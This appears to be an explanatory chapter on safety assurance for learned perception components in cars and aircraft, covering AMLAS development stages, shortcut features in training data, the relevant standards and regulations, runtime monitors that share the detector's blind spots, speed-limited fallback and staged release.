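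In the first stage, scoping, engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and work out what the component must do to prevent them. For the stop-sign detector, one requirement is to find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Engineers also describe the operating environment, which gives them their first chance to catch a bad choice of inputs. If the description includes fog, they can ask which of the car's sensors work in fog.

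Next, the developers turn these requirements into measurable ones. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision, a combined score for finding and locating objects, of at least 0.90 across all the listed conditions. The score combines misses with false detections, so developers have to show that reaching 0.90 guarantees the original limits. For the obstacle detector, it would be simpler to keep the 7% limit on misses and require it separately for people with and without shadows. Developers don't have to test for shadows at any later stage unless shadows are on the list of conditions.

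The third stage covers data, which must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Balance means having enough examples of each class. It does not prevent shortcuts, because a dataset with 5,000 images of people who all cast shadows and 5,000 of empty roads is still balanced. Completeness means having examples of every listed condition in every class. Counting the images of people with and without shadows would show that there are none without. A log of who appears in each image, and where and when it was taken, would expose near-copies shared between the training and test sets.

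A spurious feature can still remain in the training data. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the developers remove images of signs that British roads don't have. But German signs usually stand on the right of the road and British ones on the left, so a detector trained on the remaining images could still learn to associate signs with the right side of the road.

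The fourth stage is training and model selection, and its evidence is a development log and the results on an internal test set. The log should record the gap between training and validation error and the number of candidate models the team has tried, to expose over-fitting. It should also record how the models from several training runs perform on people without shadows, to expose an unstable choice of features. Paterson and colleagues start from a network built for a lorry to save computing time. Shortcuts that network learned may carry over, so the log should also record what it was trained on.

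In the fifth stage, engineers who did not build the model verify it on data that its developers have never used. If the miss rate is much higher than in the internal test, the developers may have over-fitted the model to their own tests, or the verification data may just be harder, because engineers following AMLAS deliberately fill them with difficult cases. To tell which, the engineers also need a fresh sample collected in the same way as the internal test set. Tests on held-out towns and paired shadow tests also belong in this stage.

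The National Academies also want the verification team to write its own data requirements. If a separate team films on the same sunny track as the developers, its data will contain the same shortcut and won't reveal that the component relies on it. The team also needs new data after each round of repairs, as with a scenario suite.

Proofs can supplement tests. Paterson and colleagues describe a tool that can prove that fog below a certain density will not change the classification of any image in the verification set. The proof applies only to those images and to the tool's mathematical model of fog. According to the National Academies, verification methods of this kind still fall orders of magnitude short of the scale of current perception networks.

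The sixth stage is deployment. Engineers repeat the verification tests on the car's computer, because it may store the network's parameters less precisely than the developers' machines do. For the obstacle detector, they would replay the same scenes through the car's camera and software. A higher miss rate would show that the inputs or the model had changed during deployment. Hazards can also appear later. The team behind a prostate-cancer tool already in clinical use had to reopen its hazard analysis because of a hazard nobody had foreseen, in which the tool gave a correct diagnosis but marked the map of the tissue incompletely.

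### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

Most of the detailed advice on learned components is voluntary, and the binding rules tend to be more general. The US emergency-braking standard specifies what a car must do in certain tests, but not how its maker should split the training data. The European Union's AI Act, which is also binding, requires developers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that represent the intended setting. It applies indirectly to aircraft and cars, because regulators must take its requirements into account when they write their own rules.

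EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for this purpose. Unmanned Airspace reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add them to the regulations for each area of aviation.

Under the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance, applicants should divide their data into three sets that meet stated requirements for independence. They should also provide numerical bounds on the generalisation gap and check them on the test data. These bounds assume that new data come from the same distribution, so a detector that relies on shadows could satisfy them. A third issue, which adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, was still a proposal when EASA (2026) described its work to a conference that September.

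The main document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers unsafe behaviour caused by a model's weaknesses as well as by ordinary faults. The scope of ISO's draft included data quality and completeness, design measures that limit failures, and the evidence for a safety argument. The document does not detail particular methods such as deep networks. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full International Standard, and manufacturers must follow it only if a regulator or contract requires it. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. The general requirements of its successor, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, became a registered project only on 7 October.

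ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, applies across industries. Nemko, a certification company, notes that as a technical report it offers information and good practice but sets no mandatory requirements. A technical specification, TS 22440, is due to follow. TR 5469 distinguishes AI used inside a safety function from AI that controls equipment protected by a conventional safety function. In the second case, safety depends less on the learned component's test results.

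In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published principles for good machine-learning practice in medical devices. The principles advise developers to keep training and test data independent, and to consider whether shared patients, hospitals or methods of acquiring data could link them. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices also recommends reporting results for subgroups and planning how to monitor performance after release. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, does not bind manufacturers, but the law requires most higher-risk devices to have the agency's authorisation before sale, so a company that ignores the advice has to convince the reviewers in some other way.

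### Why monitors share the component's blind spots

A runtime monitor watches the component in operation and triggers a safe response when its output should not be trusted. Relying on the component's own confidence is risky because over-fitted networks are often over-confident. A common alternative is a novelty detector, which measures how far a new image $x$ is from the training images $x_i$:

$$d(x) = \min_i \|e(x) - e(x_i)\|$$

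Here $e(x)$ stands for the features that a network extracts from the image. The monitor raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold.

The National Academies explain that a monitor based on distance between features can fail because a deep network represents only what its training task requires. If a new kind of object differs from a familiar one along a direction that did not vary in the training data, the network may give both almost the same features. The distance is then small and the monitor raises no alarm. Training on more varied data helps, but nobody can guarantee, or check before deployment, that the data include every direction that will matter.

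Suppose the obstacle detector reduces each image to two numbers, 3 for a shadow and 0.5 for a human outline, with 0 when either is absent. A person in sunshine becomes (3, 0.5) and an empty road (0, 0). A person under cloud becomes (0, 0.5), only 0.5 away from an empty road, and the detector misses them. Because the monitor uses the same features, it does not flag the image as unusual if its alarm threshold is a distance of 1.

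A separate monitor can have the same fault as the detector if it learns from the same images. Say the detector misses 1% of people in sunshine, and the monitor catches 90% of those misses. The detector misses half of the people under cloud, and the monitor catches only 5% of those misses. If 30% of people appear under cloud, the two together miss 14.3% of people, whereas tests in sunshine would have measured 0.1%.

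Safety also depends on how the system responds to an alarm. SMIRK has a learned monitor that compares detected objects with the pedestrians in its training data. If an object looks too unfamiliar, the car does not brake for it. This prevents ghost braking for odd shapes, but the car could also fail to brake for an unusual-looking pedestrian.

Some checks do not need training data. Software can calculate the sun's position from the time and the car's location, and can notice when images arrive late or overexposed. A radar can help too, but developers need to measure how many of the camera's misses it would catch. Recognising fog usually does take a learned component, which will make its own mistakes. (The monitor in NHTSA's Tesla investigation has this task of recognising poor visibility.)

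False alarms limit how sensitive any monitor can be. At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per image produces 36 false alarms an hour. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but this delays the reaction.

### Fallback, staged release and drift

After an alarm, the car needs a response that is simple enough to verify. One option is to limit the speed so that the car can always stop within the distance $D$ that it can reliably see. With a reaction time $t$ and braking at $a$ metres per second squared, the speed $v$ must satisfy

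$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le D$$

If the car can see 30 metres and reacts in one second, the limit is about 55 km/h on a dry road, where $a$ is 8, and 43 km/h on a wet one, where $a$ is 4. An engineer can check this rule for every speed, whereas checking a neural network on every image is impossible. But the rule depends on a correct value of $D$, and it provides no protection if the monitor never raises the alarm. Slowing down suddenly in fast traffic is also a hazard, so a full stop is not always the safest fallback.

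Staged release limits the harm from undetected faults. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and a new version has a dangerous fault once every 100,000 miles. Releasing it to every car would cause about 20 events in the first week. Releasing it to 5% of them would cause about one, with a 63% chance of at least one. For a fault that appears once in 1.5 million miles, the small group would need 15 weeks to produce one event on average. Staging therefore exposes frequent faults quickly but rare ones slowly. The first cars also need to drive in the conditions that worry the engineers, since a trial in a dry summer won't reveal a problem with fog.

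After full release, developers continue to track drift by comparing the conditions that the cars meet with those they assumed, such as the share of driving in fog, and by watching whether errors become more common. They can sometimes check a car's outputs soon afterwards. The National Academies note that a car can observe where a pedestrian actually went within seconds of predicting it. Likewise, if the detector first reports someone at 15 metres who was in plain view at 40, developers can find the miss automatically in the recording. If the car never detects a person, the recording has no later detection to reveal the miss, so developers need another sensor or people who review a random sample of recordings.

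### Does following a process show that a system is safe?

One objection to methods like AMLAS is that a complete set of documents may show only that the developers were diligent. People who set out to argue that a system is safe may also overlook evidence that it is not. In 2006, for example, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case had failed to identify the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway.

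Paterson and colleagues can point to safety cases for a wildfire alert system, a tool that recommends sepsis treatment, and SMIRK. These cases show that engineers can apply AMLAS, but they do not compare failure rates with and without it. Paterson and colleagues themselves list basic open questions, including how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid.

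The best reply builds on Littlewood and Strigini's point that a judgement after testing also depends on what people believed beforehand. For example, suppose a detector misses either 1% or 15% of people under cloud, and it finds all 20 people in a small test. Someone who initially thought the 1% rate was 50% likely should now consider it 95% likely, but someone who started at 10% should only reach 70%. Knowing that the developers followed a good process could justify the higher starting point. But nobody has counted how often detectors built this way turn out well, so the size of that adjustment is a matter of opinion.

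The dispute is easier to settle for individual steps than for a whole process. A step provides evidence of safety to the extent that an unsafe component would probably have produced a different result. A certificate that the image labellers had suitable training would be the same whether or not the detector relies on shadows, so it is not evidence on that point. A paired shadow test can provide that evidence, as long as the team would have kept a bad result in the safety case.
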